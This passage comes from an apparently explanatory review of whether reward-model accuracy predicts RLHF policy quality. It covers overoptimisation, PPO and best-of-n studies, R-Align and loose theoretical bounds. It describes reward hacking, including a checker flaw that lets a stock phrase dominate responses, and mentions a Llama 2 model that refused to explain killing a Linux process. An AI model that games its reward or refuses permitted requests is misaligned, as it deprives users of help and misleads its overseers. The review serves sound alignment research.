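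They also worked out what accuracy would imply if the errors were independent and normally distributed. A fixed share $s$ of any gain in the reward model's score would then be a gain in true reward. They calculated the relation numerically, but it has a simple exact form:

$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(\mathrm{acc} - \tfrac12)\big)$$

At 65% accuracy, 21% of the gains in a reward model's score would become gains in true reward. The share would be 50% at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

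Some measurements were far from this relation. When the judge was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, its score hardly fell as the number of draws grew, but when it was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, its score fell noticeably for nearly every stand-in, including some with similar accuracy. Accuracy therefore didn't determine how severe overoptimisation became, even among reward models that differed only in their label noise.

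### Wide and narrow ranges of accuracy

A correlation is weaker when the compared items are similar. Height predicts success in basketball across the whole population, but much less well within a professional team, where everyone is tall. In the PPO experiments on RewardBench 2, accuracy likewise predicts the trained model's performance less well among reward models with similar accuracy.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They scored each policy on nine standard tasks, on which the starting model averaged 54.1. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on a slightly different set of tasks. A reward model that guessed at random would score 25 on the benchmark.

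| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Same, but weak | 3 | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 |
| Built on a different model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8 and 67.1 | 58.5 and 57.0 | 49.2 and 50.0 |

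The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.88 across the twelve reward models in the first two rows, but −0.26 across the nine in the first row alone. A very poor reward model produces a poor policy, but above a score of about 50, gaining almost 20 more points did not improve the policy. Malik and colleagues point out that the policies from these higher-scoring reward models all did about as well as a model trained with DPO on the same preference data. The DPO model scored 60.3.

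A single outlier can also produce most of a correlation. The correlation is 0.72 across all 17 reward models but 0.21 without the weakest one.

The nine reward models may still have differed in quality despite the levelling-off. Each result comes from the best checkpoint across several training runs, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. The nine tasks also measure skills such as mathematics and following instructions, while the reward models had learned to predict which responses GPT-4o preferred. A more accurate reward model may have improved the policy's responses in ways that the tasks didn't measure.

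Wen and colleagues found a similar effect of range. They trained one set of reward models from language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and another from a single language model, using different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well in the second set, possibly because those reward models were so similar.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before naming the better response. The two had almost the same accuracy. RRM-32B chose correctly on 74.7% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. Their accuracies on two other benchmarks were also within a percentage point of each other. Each reward model was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B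 kept improving on a set of standard tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Their explanation is that RRM-32B often chose the right response for a bad reason. In their example, someone says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model prefers the kinder reply because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to use bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

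Lai and colleagues then trained new reward models with two methods. One rewarded every correct verdict. The other, R-Align, rewarded a correct verdict only if the reasoning behind it matched the reference, according to a check by a second language model. The table shows each reward model's results on HelpSteer3 and the average score of the policy trained with it. Before this training, the policy's average score was 53.9.

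| Reward model | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with matching reasoning | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

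Across these six and RRM-32B, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the policy's score, while the share of correct verdicts with matching reasoning correlated at 0.95. The gap was about as large on the other two benchmarks.

The low figure for accuracy comes mostly from RRM-32B. Among the six reward models in the table, the correlation for accuracy is 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and about 0.65 on the other two benchmarks, while the correlation for matching reasoning on HelpSteer3 is 0.90. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide within one family of reward models but failed on the one model outside it, which is where a developer choosing between published reward models would most need it.

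Comparing reward models of the same size gives stronger evidence that reasoning matters. R-Align raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy by only 0.2 points over training on verdicts, but the resulting policy scored 2.1 points higher. However, Google's Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and labeled which reasoning matched them. Lai and colleagues checked these labels against human annotators, but the measure may still partly reflect how closely a reward model resembles Gemini.

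### Matching the reward model to the policy and the task

The three reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores in the PPO experiment were the best at choosing among 16 responses but produced some of the worst policies. Malik and colleagues built these reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used them to train Tulu 3 8B SFT. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model and differ only in their later training, so a small mismatch was apparently enough to lower the policies' scores by about four points. The gap remained when they repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty.

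Different prompts had a smaller effect. Two reward models shared the policy's lineage but were trained on a different preference dataset from the one that supplied the PPO prompts. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, compared with about 60 for policies trained with matched reward models. These differences are suggestive at best, because there were only five mismatched reward models in all.

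Nobody has established why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, but they didn't show that this causes the drop. Another possibility, suggested by the theory of coverage, is that a reward model that shares the policy's origins is more accurate on the new kinds of responses the policy keeps producing during PPO. In best-of-16, all the responses come from the unchanged starting model, so only accuracy on that model's responses matters.

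Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts performance better when it is measured on responses from their starting model. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses had a stronger effect than their origin. For PPO, accuracy predicted performance best on pairs of a very good and a middling response, and for best-of-n on pairs of a middling and a poor one. This fits the idea that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so the reward model has to tell good responses from very good ones.

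The subject of an accuracy test also affects how well its scores predict the trained policy's results. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CARB from 8,576 prompts about the knowledge, values, safety norms and language of ten cultures. They trained policies with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and tested the policies on three sets of questions about different cultures. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results ($r^2 > 0.6$), compared with less than 10% for scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages.

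A benchmark thus predicted the outcome far better when it tested the skill that the researchers later measured. But GPT-4o helped write and translate the CARB prompts and also graded the policies on two of the three sets of questions, so its biases could have raised the correlation.

Measuring accuracy and outcome on the same subject didn't help in every experiment. Wen and colleagues compared the two separately for chat, code, mathematics and safety prompts. Accuracy on mathematics predicted best-of-n results on mathematics fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61, but for PPO the correlation was only 0.15. They suggest this is because PPO trains on all the prompts together, so learning on one kind affects the others, while best-of-n treats each prompt separately.

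A developer can also restore the match during training by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting a run of distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final true reward by $\beta d \log k$, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up. They didn't test this, and they expect the formula to stop holding when the rounds are too short.

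### How long to optimise

One of the highest correlations between accuracy and outcome comes from mild optimisation. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the results and the models' RewardBench 2 scores. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8, compared with at most about 6.2 in the best-of-1,280 experiments of Wen and colleagues and up to 10 in those of Gao and colleagues.

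The ranking of two reward models can reverse as optimisation continues. Suppose their best-of-n curves follow the formula above, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for the first and $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for the second. With 4 draws, the first gives a true reward of 0.64 and the second 0.57. With 100 draws, the first gives 1.00 and the second 1.16. The curves cross at about 15 draws, so an experiment with fewer draws and one with more would rank the reward models in opposite orders, each correct for the number of draws it used.

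Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, so divergence can't serve as a common measure of optimisation for the two methods. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each step of PPO changes the policy that the previous step produced. The two methods look more alike when one plots the true reward against the reward model's score.

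In the same experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the judge's score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The finding means that studies with different penalties in effect use different lengths of training.

The experiments also report results from different points in training. Malik and colleagues took the best checkpoint, which hides any later decline. Lai and colleagues saw the collapse with RRM-32B because they tested the policy at intervals throughout training. A developer who has a reliable test of the policy can also pick the best checkpoint, so the levelling-off on RewardBench 2 is good news for them. Without such a test, a developer can't tell from the rising reward when to stop.

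### Who judges the result

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the surprising result that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, a family of language models from 2020, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the relevance, factuality and completeness of the answers. To vary the accuracy, Chen and colleagues saved each reward model at many points in its training.

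| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

The judges were other reward models, and they were less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model they were judging. The judges were wrong in 22% to 30% of cases, so the experiment had no reliable measure of which policy was better.

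Even random mistakes by the judge would make real differences hard to see. Suppose a judge is wrong about 30% of relevant answers and 30% of irrelevant ones, and gives one verdict on each of the dataset's 948 test questions. If one policy's answers are relevant 5 percentage points more often than another's, the judge will record an average difference of only 2 points. The standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so the worse policy would often score higher.

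The comparison is also biased toward moderate accuracy, because many of the saved reward models had moderate accuracy and only a few were near the top of the range. If luck affects every result, the highest one will usually come from the larger group. Chen and colleagues report the main results as three-dimensional surface plots, which makes it hard to judge how large the differences were.

Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models gave rewards better suited to each task. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, its rewards were higher but less variable, and for completeness they were lower but more variable, so no single property of the rewards explains the result across all three tasks. Chen and colleagues also stopped training once the policy's KL divergence passed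 a threshold, so some reward models may have had less time than others to influence the policy.

Less accurate reward models can in principle produce better policies, as the invented "Swapped" and "Flat" examples showed. But the T5 experiment is weak evidence that moderate accuracy is generally best.

A judge that closely resembles the reward model under test may share its errors. If both overrate long answers, for example, a policy that exploits this will seem to improve. Gao and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both used judges with the same architecture as the reward models they tested. Gao and colleagues also trained the reward models on the judge's own labels, while in the experiments of Wen and colleagues the judge and the reward models shared a base model and most of their training data. Gao and colleagues say that strong correlation between reward models could keep their results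 from carrying over to people. They add that their design can't detect cases where people's choices differ from what they want, such as when a labeler picks a response that only appears to meet the request.

### When the right answer is known

A program can often check responses to mathematics and programming tasks, so experiments on these tasks don't need a simulated judge. They can directly test whether training on a learned reward model improves a policy's true performance.

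Lai and colleagues found that all six reward models in the table above raised the policy's average score over eight tests. The rise came from tests of conversation and open-ended writing. Four of the other tests were two years of a US mathematics competition, a set of difficult science questions and a set of programming problems. On these four, the policy ended below its starting level in 22 of the 24 combinations of reward model and test. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on verdicts, the policy's score on the 2025 competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

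The policies could have become worse at mathematics even if the reward models judged it correctly, because the training prompts came from a collection of human preferences between chatbots, and a policy trained mostly on conversation can lose skill elsewhere. The quality of the reward model did affect the size of the drop, though. On the 2025 competition, R-Align reduced it from 9.3 points to 3.4 for the smaller reward model and from 2.8 to 0.4 for the larger.

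An experimenter can also start from an exact checker and add errors at a chosen rate. The effect depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but accepts a wrong answer with probability $f_+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $f_-$, deciding afresh each time. The average reward for a response is then

$$f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)\,r^*$$

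This is the true reward, shrunk and shifted, as in the "Flat" example. If both error rates are 20%, the gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks to 0.6, which has the same effect as making the KL penalty 1.7 times as strong. If both are 40%, the gap shrinks to 0.2, equivalent to a penalty five times as strong. Training also becomes slower, because small differences are harder to detect. With both error rates at 40% and a success rate near 50%, measuring an improvement equally well takes about 25 times as many samples as it would without errors. But correct answers still earn more on average, so with enough samples the policy will improve.

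Random mistakes in preference labels also do little harm. If people prefer one response 75% of the time and an experimenter flips 15% of the labels at random, that response is still labeled as preferred 67.5% of the time. With enough data, a reward model will learn the right order. The label flips in the experiments of Wen and colleagues therefore had mainly the same effect as reducing the amount of data. They didn't create the shared biases, such as a preference for longer responses, that cause problems in real reward models.

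Reversing most of the labels teaches a reward model to rank responses in the wrong order. Malik and colleagues deliberately flipped preferences to produce some of their weak reward models. The one that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below chance, lowered the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0, while the one that scored 22.1, close to chance, left it at 54.2.

A learned reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same response, so more samples don't average the error away. Suppose a checker's only mistake is that it always accepts a certain stock phrase, which the starting model gives instead of an answer once in 1,000 attempts. The phrase and the correct answers get the same reward, so KL-penalised training raises their probabilities by the same factor. On a problem the model solves half the time, the phrase therefore never makes up more than 0.2% of responses. On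 a problem the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, the phrase starts out ten times as common as a correct answer and stays so. With a weak penalty, it ends up as about 91% of responses.

Unlike a checker that gives only 0 or 1, a learned reward model can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If it did, the phrase would come to dominate the trained model's answers on the easy problem as well. Experiments that add random errors to an exact checker therefore test a much milder kind of error than those theorists worry about in learned reward models.

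## Why do many of these papers prove guarantees without testing them on language models?

Although their proofs contain unmeasured assumptions, five of the eight theory papers in the table trained language models. Only Zhu and colleagues used neither a language model nor a reward model built from one.

| Theory paper | Kind of experiment | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2023) | Simulation | The greedy policy's failure with four responses, and two ways of fitting rankings |
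| Kwa and colleagues (2024) | Measurement on existing reward models | Whether the scores have heavy tails |
| Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) | Selection among a language model's responses, without training | Whether accuracy falls as the number of draws grows |
| Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) | Language-model training, and simulated control tasks | KL and chi-squared penalties |
| Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) | Language-model training | χPO against DPO |
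| Razin and colleagues (2025) | Language-model training | Whether reward variance predicts how fast the true reward rises |
| *Beyond RLHF* (2025) | Language-model training | New training objectives against existing ones, on summaries and chat |
| Shang and colleagues (2026) | Language-model training | Whether weighting ranking errors by their harm predicts the trained policy better than accuracy does |

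Li and colleagues also report checking their results empirically, but their theory starts from the true reward. Even a perfect match between theory and experiment therefore wouldn't test how a reward model's errors affect a policy.

An experiment on a language model can still leave the guarantee untested. The theorem behind χPO bounds regret in terms of the number of comparisons and the coverage of the best policy. The experiment compared χPO's win rate with DPO's, but a higher win rate doesn't show whether regret stayed within that bound.

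Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum. In their main experiment, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts. This correlation supports the prediction that reward rises faster when variance is higher, but it can't confirm the cube root.

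### Obstacles to a test

A limit on regret is hard to check because nobody can observe the true reward. Razin and colleagues say that evaluating policies with people is expensive, so they used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as a simulated judge. They also relabelled the preference data with ArmoRM's scores before training their own reward models. The relabelled data therefore followed a single reward, and the experiment couldn't test whether people's choices do.

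Tasks with checkable answers don't need a simulated judge, but their rewards can also be wrong. Shang and colleagues point out that automatic rewards for mathematics usually ignore intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are incomplete.

The guarantees also depend on coverage. If every response can have an unrelated reward, calculating coverage exactly is infeasible because the calculation has to include every possible text. Fixed features make it much easier. With 4,096 features, the bound from Zhu and colleagues uses a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which a laptop can invert. But the bound also uses the average features of the best policy, which is unknown. A developer could substitute a known policy, since the guarantee holds against any chosen policy. Li and colleagues raise a more basic problem, that high-dimensional data rarely satisfy the coverage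 conditions in earlier proofs.

Some of the algorithms can't run on a language model. The pessimistic method searches a set of plausible reward functions for the one that makes each policy look worst. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it "may not be directly implementable" when the reward is a neural network. They suggest approximations such as Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. They also argue that their analysis gives a rationale for InstructGPT's KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model. But an experiment on an approximation doesn't test the original theorem, and the KL penalty can't cancel the error term the way pessimistic proofs require.

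Many proofs also analyse a policy that real training doesn't reach. Zhu and colleagues study a greedy policy, and they list the usual practice of fine-tuning a pre-trained model as an open problem. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) first compares RLHF with DPO by assuming an oracle that finds the exact optimum of every training objective. It then replaces the oracle with iterative algorithms, using a version of natural policy gradient for RLHF. In its standard form, natural policy gradient adjusts each step using a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Razin and colleagues call the method impractical for large language models because it requires inverting that matrix. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

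Razin and colleagues say that earlier analyses mostly concern specialised algorithms that differ from standard RLHF. Their own theorems cover ordinary policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, but all of them assume exact gradients, which would require scoring every possible response. Some also assume a model with a separate adjustable parameter for each response.

The authors describe these obstacles mostly as limitations of the theory or reasons for choosing a method. The same obstacles may have discouraged them from running experiments, but this is an inference. Another likely reason, also an inference, is that theorists regard a proof as a complete contribution. The experiments section in Zhu and colleagues fits this explanation. It cites more than a dozen empirical papers by other researchers as evidence that the methods work, then simulates the paper's own counterexample.

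### A bound larger than the whole reward scale

A bound can also be too loose for any experiment to contradict. Consider the theorem of Zhu and colleagues on fitting a reward model. If the data cover every direction, its formal version limits the typical error in the predicted reward gaps to

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}$$

where $R$ is the largest distance of any reward from zero. Suppose the reward model has 4,096 features, as many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters do in their last layer, and trains on 100,000 comparisons. All rewards lie within 5 of zero, so no policy can have a regret above 10. The theorem doesn't specify $C$, so we set it to 1, and we take $\delta = 0.05$.

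The formal limit is then 30, because the theorem multiplies the square root, 0.20, by $1/\gamma$, which is about 150. The informal version in the paper's introduction omits $\gamma$, so it would give a limit of 0.20, which looks useful.

| Version | $1/\gamma$ | Limit on the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Informal, without $\gamma$ | – | 0.20 |
| Formal, as stated | 150 | 30 |
| Formal, with the range doubled | 22,000 | 4,500 |

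The doubled range is the safer choice because two rewards within 5 of zero can differ by 10, and people's choices depend on the difference. A later theorem in the same paper, about splitting rankings into pairs, uses the doubled range, although it describes the same method as the earlier theorem when rankings contain only two responses. Nika and colleagues also double the range.

Setting $C$ to 1 is reasonable because, with this many features, retracing the proof gives a constant of about 1. A slightly tighter argument gives about 0.5. Even with 0.5, the formal limit would be 15.

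A limit on regret also requires multiplying by the best policy's coverage term. Suppose there is a single prompt, and the best response differs from the reference response about as much as the two responses in a typical comparison do from each other. The coverage term is then about $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$, which raises the limit from 30 to about 1,900. Averaging over many prompts can make the term much smaller, but it would have to fall below about 0.33 before the limit could exclude even the worst possible policy.

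More data would lower the formal limit slowly. Before the coverage term is included, the limit falls to 10 at about 930,000 comparisons and to 1 at about 93 million. With the doubled range, reaching the same limits takes about 20 billion and 2 trillion comparisons.

Most of the excess comes from $\gamma$, which is set as if every comparison were as uninformative as the most lopsided one possible. If the true gaps were all about 1, a standard large-sample estimate of the typical error would be about 0.5, so the reward model could be fairly accurate even though the guarantee is too loose to rule anything out. The limit depends heavily on the range of the rewards. If they all lay within 1 of zero, the limit with the doubled range would be 1.9, just below the largest possible regret of 2.

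Li and colleagues' theorem on recovering the reward's weights exactly has an even larger requirement of at least $2 \times 10^{14}$ prompts, given the same number of features, the same range of rewards and $\beta = 1$. They treat this as an ideal case and prove their main bound under a weaker coverage condition.

An experimenter who tested the limit of 30 would learn nothing about it, because regrets of 1 and 9 are both consistent with it. This may be another reason theorists don't compare their bounds with measurements, although Zhu and colleagues don't mention it.

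### Objective mismatch

Developers routinely measure reward models and policies, but their measurements rarely test these theorems. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe the underlying problem as objective mismatch, a term from research on agents that learn to predict their environment and use those predictions to choose actions. An agent trained only for accurate predictions may predict well in situations that don't matter for its task and badly in those that do.

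Lambert and Calandra argue that RLHF developers treat three quantities as if they were linked: the reward model's agreement with held-out preferences, the policy's score during training, and the finished model's results on evaluations. Developers commonly take a rising score as evidence that the model is improving, but Lambert and Calandra describe the assumed correlation between that score and later evaluations as "not proven".

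One paper describes a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, as if the request concerned killing a living creature. The paper suggests that reward models can give too much credit to cautious phrases that don't help the user, and that training then exploits this.

A theorem about regret relates the preference data to the policy's true reward, so a test has to use the same goal for both. Developers often change the goal, for example by training on preferences between chatbot responses and then testing the policy on mathematics. A poor result then doesn't show whether the theorem's assumptions are wrong.

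*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and doesn't measure how strong the links it describes are. Later experiments show that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, but a correlation between benchmark scores doesn't measure how much true reward a policy lost.

### What a theorem is worth without an experiment

A proof shows that a theorem's conclusion holds whenever its assumptions do, so the theorem doesn't need an experiment to confirm it.

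Proofs can contain mistakes, though, and a simulation can help find them or support a result where the proof has a gap. Zhu and colleagues thank a reader for pointing out mistakes in an early proof of their lower bound. One step in their published proof that greedy policies can fail works only above 500 comparisons. The greedy policy also failed in their simulation, which covered 10 to 500 comparisons with 100 repetitions at each size, so the simulation supports the theorem where the proof is incomplete.

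A counterexample can also refute a general claim without any data, and no result from a real language model could reverse the refutation. The four-response example shows that collecting more comparisons doesn't always lead to a good greedy policy. Razin and colleagues prove that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, so accuracy alone can't determine how well a reward model works.

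A loose bound can still show which variable matters. The limit of 30 is useless for predicting regret, but the formula correctly implies that very lopsided comparisons provide little information about the size of a reward gap.

Razin and colleagues provide a stronger example. Their theorem identified the importance of reward variance, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure, and in their experiment variance predicted the early gain in true reward far better than accuracy did. Accuracy on the starting model's responses correlated at −0.28 with that gain, compared with 0.83 for variance. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because they deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They note that the relationship between accuracy and reward gains can differ for other sets of reward models.

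*Beyond RLHF* argues that existing guarantees typically prove convergence to the solution of the RLHF objective under the true reward. It calls this "a tautology" because the proofs assume that the objective is the right goal. That criticism is fair when such a proof is used to justify RLHF. But the proofs do establish something, because convergence isn't automatic, as the greedy policy's failure shows.

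The paper's alternative is to assume that there is an ideal language model, $\pi^*$, and that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

$$\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} = \left(\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The left side is the odds that a person prefers $a$ to $b$, and the exponent $\gamma$ (unrelated to the one above) sets how strongly the probabilities affect the choices. The paper proves that its methods approach the ideal model at a rate of $1/n$ in KL divergence. Its approach avoids assuming that maximising reward is the right goal, but the new assumption is also a claim about people.

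The assumption looks doubtful for responses of different lengths. Suppose two responses are equally good, one with 10 tokens and the other with 200, and the ideal model gives each token a probability of about 50%. The short response is then $2^{190}$ times as probable as the long one. Even with $\gamma = 0.01$, the assumption implies that people would choose the short response 79% of the time. Researchers can check this prediction against preference data.

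The defence of pure theory therefore applies to the theorems, but not to every claim that theorists make about practice. Zhu and colleagues write that their results validate the empirical success of InstructGPT's algorithms. That follows only if InstructGPT met the theorems' conditions. The theorems treat the features as fixed, but a footnote in the paper acknowledges that OpenAI could also train them. Whether the other conditions held is an empirical question.

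They also cite the overoptimisation measured by Gao and colleagues as evidence that the greedy policy fails in practice. That evidence is weak, because the measured decline could have come from missing comparisons or from a reward model that can't represent the true reward.

Simple counting can rule out some assumptions for language models. In the part of their analysis without full coverage, Li and colleagues assume that the feature vectors of a prompt's possible responses are linearly independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. A space with 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 such vectors. A language model can give far more responses, so the assumption can hold only for a short list of them. The bound may still be approximately right for real models, but the proof can't establish that.

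A counterexample doesn't show how often a problem occurs, so we can't tell from the four-response proof how many real preference datasets have gaps like the one it relies on. Razin and colleagues likewise caution that their theorem doesn't make accurate reward models inherently poor at training policies, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

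Kwa and colleagues did more than most to connect their theorems with practice. They measured the tails of real reward models, on which the theorems' predictions depend. But they didn't train a policy on those reward models, so they couldn't observe whether the true reward would rise or fall.

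## Which studies would test the theory?

Most of the guarantees depend on five quantities that researchers could vary or measure in a real language model: the coverage of the preference data, the reward error on the policy's own responses, the kinds of response the errors affect, the tail of the error distribution, and the reward variance. Each study below covers one of them.

### Change the coverage, keep the accuracy

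In theory, two equally accurate reward models can lead to very different regret if one's training data cover a good policy better than the other's. The limits derived earlier grow with the square root of the coverage coefficient. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a number of comparisons proportional to such a coefficient is enough to reach a given regret. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error term that depends on the reward model's training error and on coverage, but gives no rule for how many labels to collect.

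An experimenter can set the coverage by mixing responses from two policies. They first train a target policy directly on whatever stands in for the true reward. They then build preference datasets in which a share $\lambda$ of the responses comes from the target and the rest from the starting model. No response can be more than $1/\lambda$ times as probable under the target as in the data, so the target's coverage coefficient is at most $1/\lambda$. The coefficient is close to that limit if the starting model rarely gives the target's responses.

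| Share of responses from the target | Coverage coefficient, at most | Limit on the target's average error, for a squared error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 25 | 0.5 |
| 16% | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| 64% | 1.6 | 0.13 |

The number of comparisons, the prompts, the underlying language model and the training settings stay the same. To match the reward models' accuracy, the experimenter can save each model at many points in its training, then pick versions with equal accuracy and squared error on held-out pairs from each model's own mixture, where the theorems measure error. With 7,500 test pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of half a percentage point.

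The study would measure the trained policy's regret against the target. If regret is about the same at 1% and at 64%, coverage is a poor guide to it in this setting, even though the bound still holds. It would help to compare training with two penalties. According to the theory, only the target's coverage should matter with a chi-squared penalty measured from the data mixture. With the usual KL penalty, regret also depends on how well the data cover the responses that training reaches.

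Data with more of the target's responses also contain better responses, which might help the reward model for reasons unrelated to coverage. A control dataset could include equally good responses that the target would rarely give, taken from an unrelated language model. If those responses reduce regret just as much, coverage doesn't explain the reduction.

Swamy and colleagues ran a related test in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper on why training with a reward model tends to beat DPO. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, then trained it further on its own responses, ranked by a reward model fitted to the same preferences. The extra round raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, from 49.7% to 59.3%. To test whether this was because reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, they repeated the experiment with a narrower dataset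 that contained only the starting model's responses. The advantage was still 8.4 points, down from 9.6. But the repeat also used preference labels from GPT-4o instead of people, so it didn't isolate the effect of narrower data. It also didn't hold accuracy fixed or measure coverage.

### Follow the error as the policy moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model becomes outdated as training changes the policy. Fitting finds the best approximation to the true reward on the starting model's responses. If the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, a different approximation becomes best once the policy's responses change, so even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses may not lead to the best policy.

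An experimenter could test this by freezing the reward model, saving the policy at KL divergences of, say, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and asking people to compare pairs of responses from each saved version. The prompts, labelers and instructions should stay the same. The reward model's measured accuracy on each version can then be compared with a prediction made by giving more weight to pairs in the original data that the later policy would be more likely to produce.

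That prediction soon becomes unreliable. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size from $n$ to about $n/C^\pi$ for single responses and $n/(C^\pi)^2$ for pairs. Since $C^\pi$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, 10,000 labelled pairs are equivalent to at most about 1,350 at a KL divergence of 1, 180 at 2, and 3 at 4. Pairing each new response with one from the starting model would avoid the squaring. But late in training the reward model scores the newer response higher almost every time, so its accuracy on those pairs would just be the policy's win rate against the starting model.

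Detecting a fall in accuracy from 72% to 67% takes about 1,330 pairs per saved version. Two people should judge each pair, because a policy's responses may become more alike during training and therefore harder to rank. If the labelers' agreement with each other falls as fast as the reward model's agreement with them, the pairs have probably become harder to rank, rather than the reward model becoming less accurate. Five versions would need about 13,300 judgments, or 665 hours at three minutes each.

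The claim would be in doubt if accuracy, adjusted for labeler agreement, stayed level as the policy changed. Two papers from 2026 report a similar result on tasks with checkable answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a language-model judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers from each 100-step training run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, a steady offset that does no harm.

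The judge's Brier score, its mean squared error against the answer key, was 0.077, compared with 0.106 for a judge that used the same language model but a standard method of measuring its confidence. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.074, about half the other judge's. The calibration result may matter less, because Wen and colleagues found that calibration error's correlation with the trained policy's performance was only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

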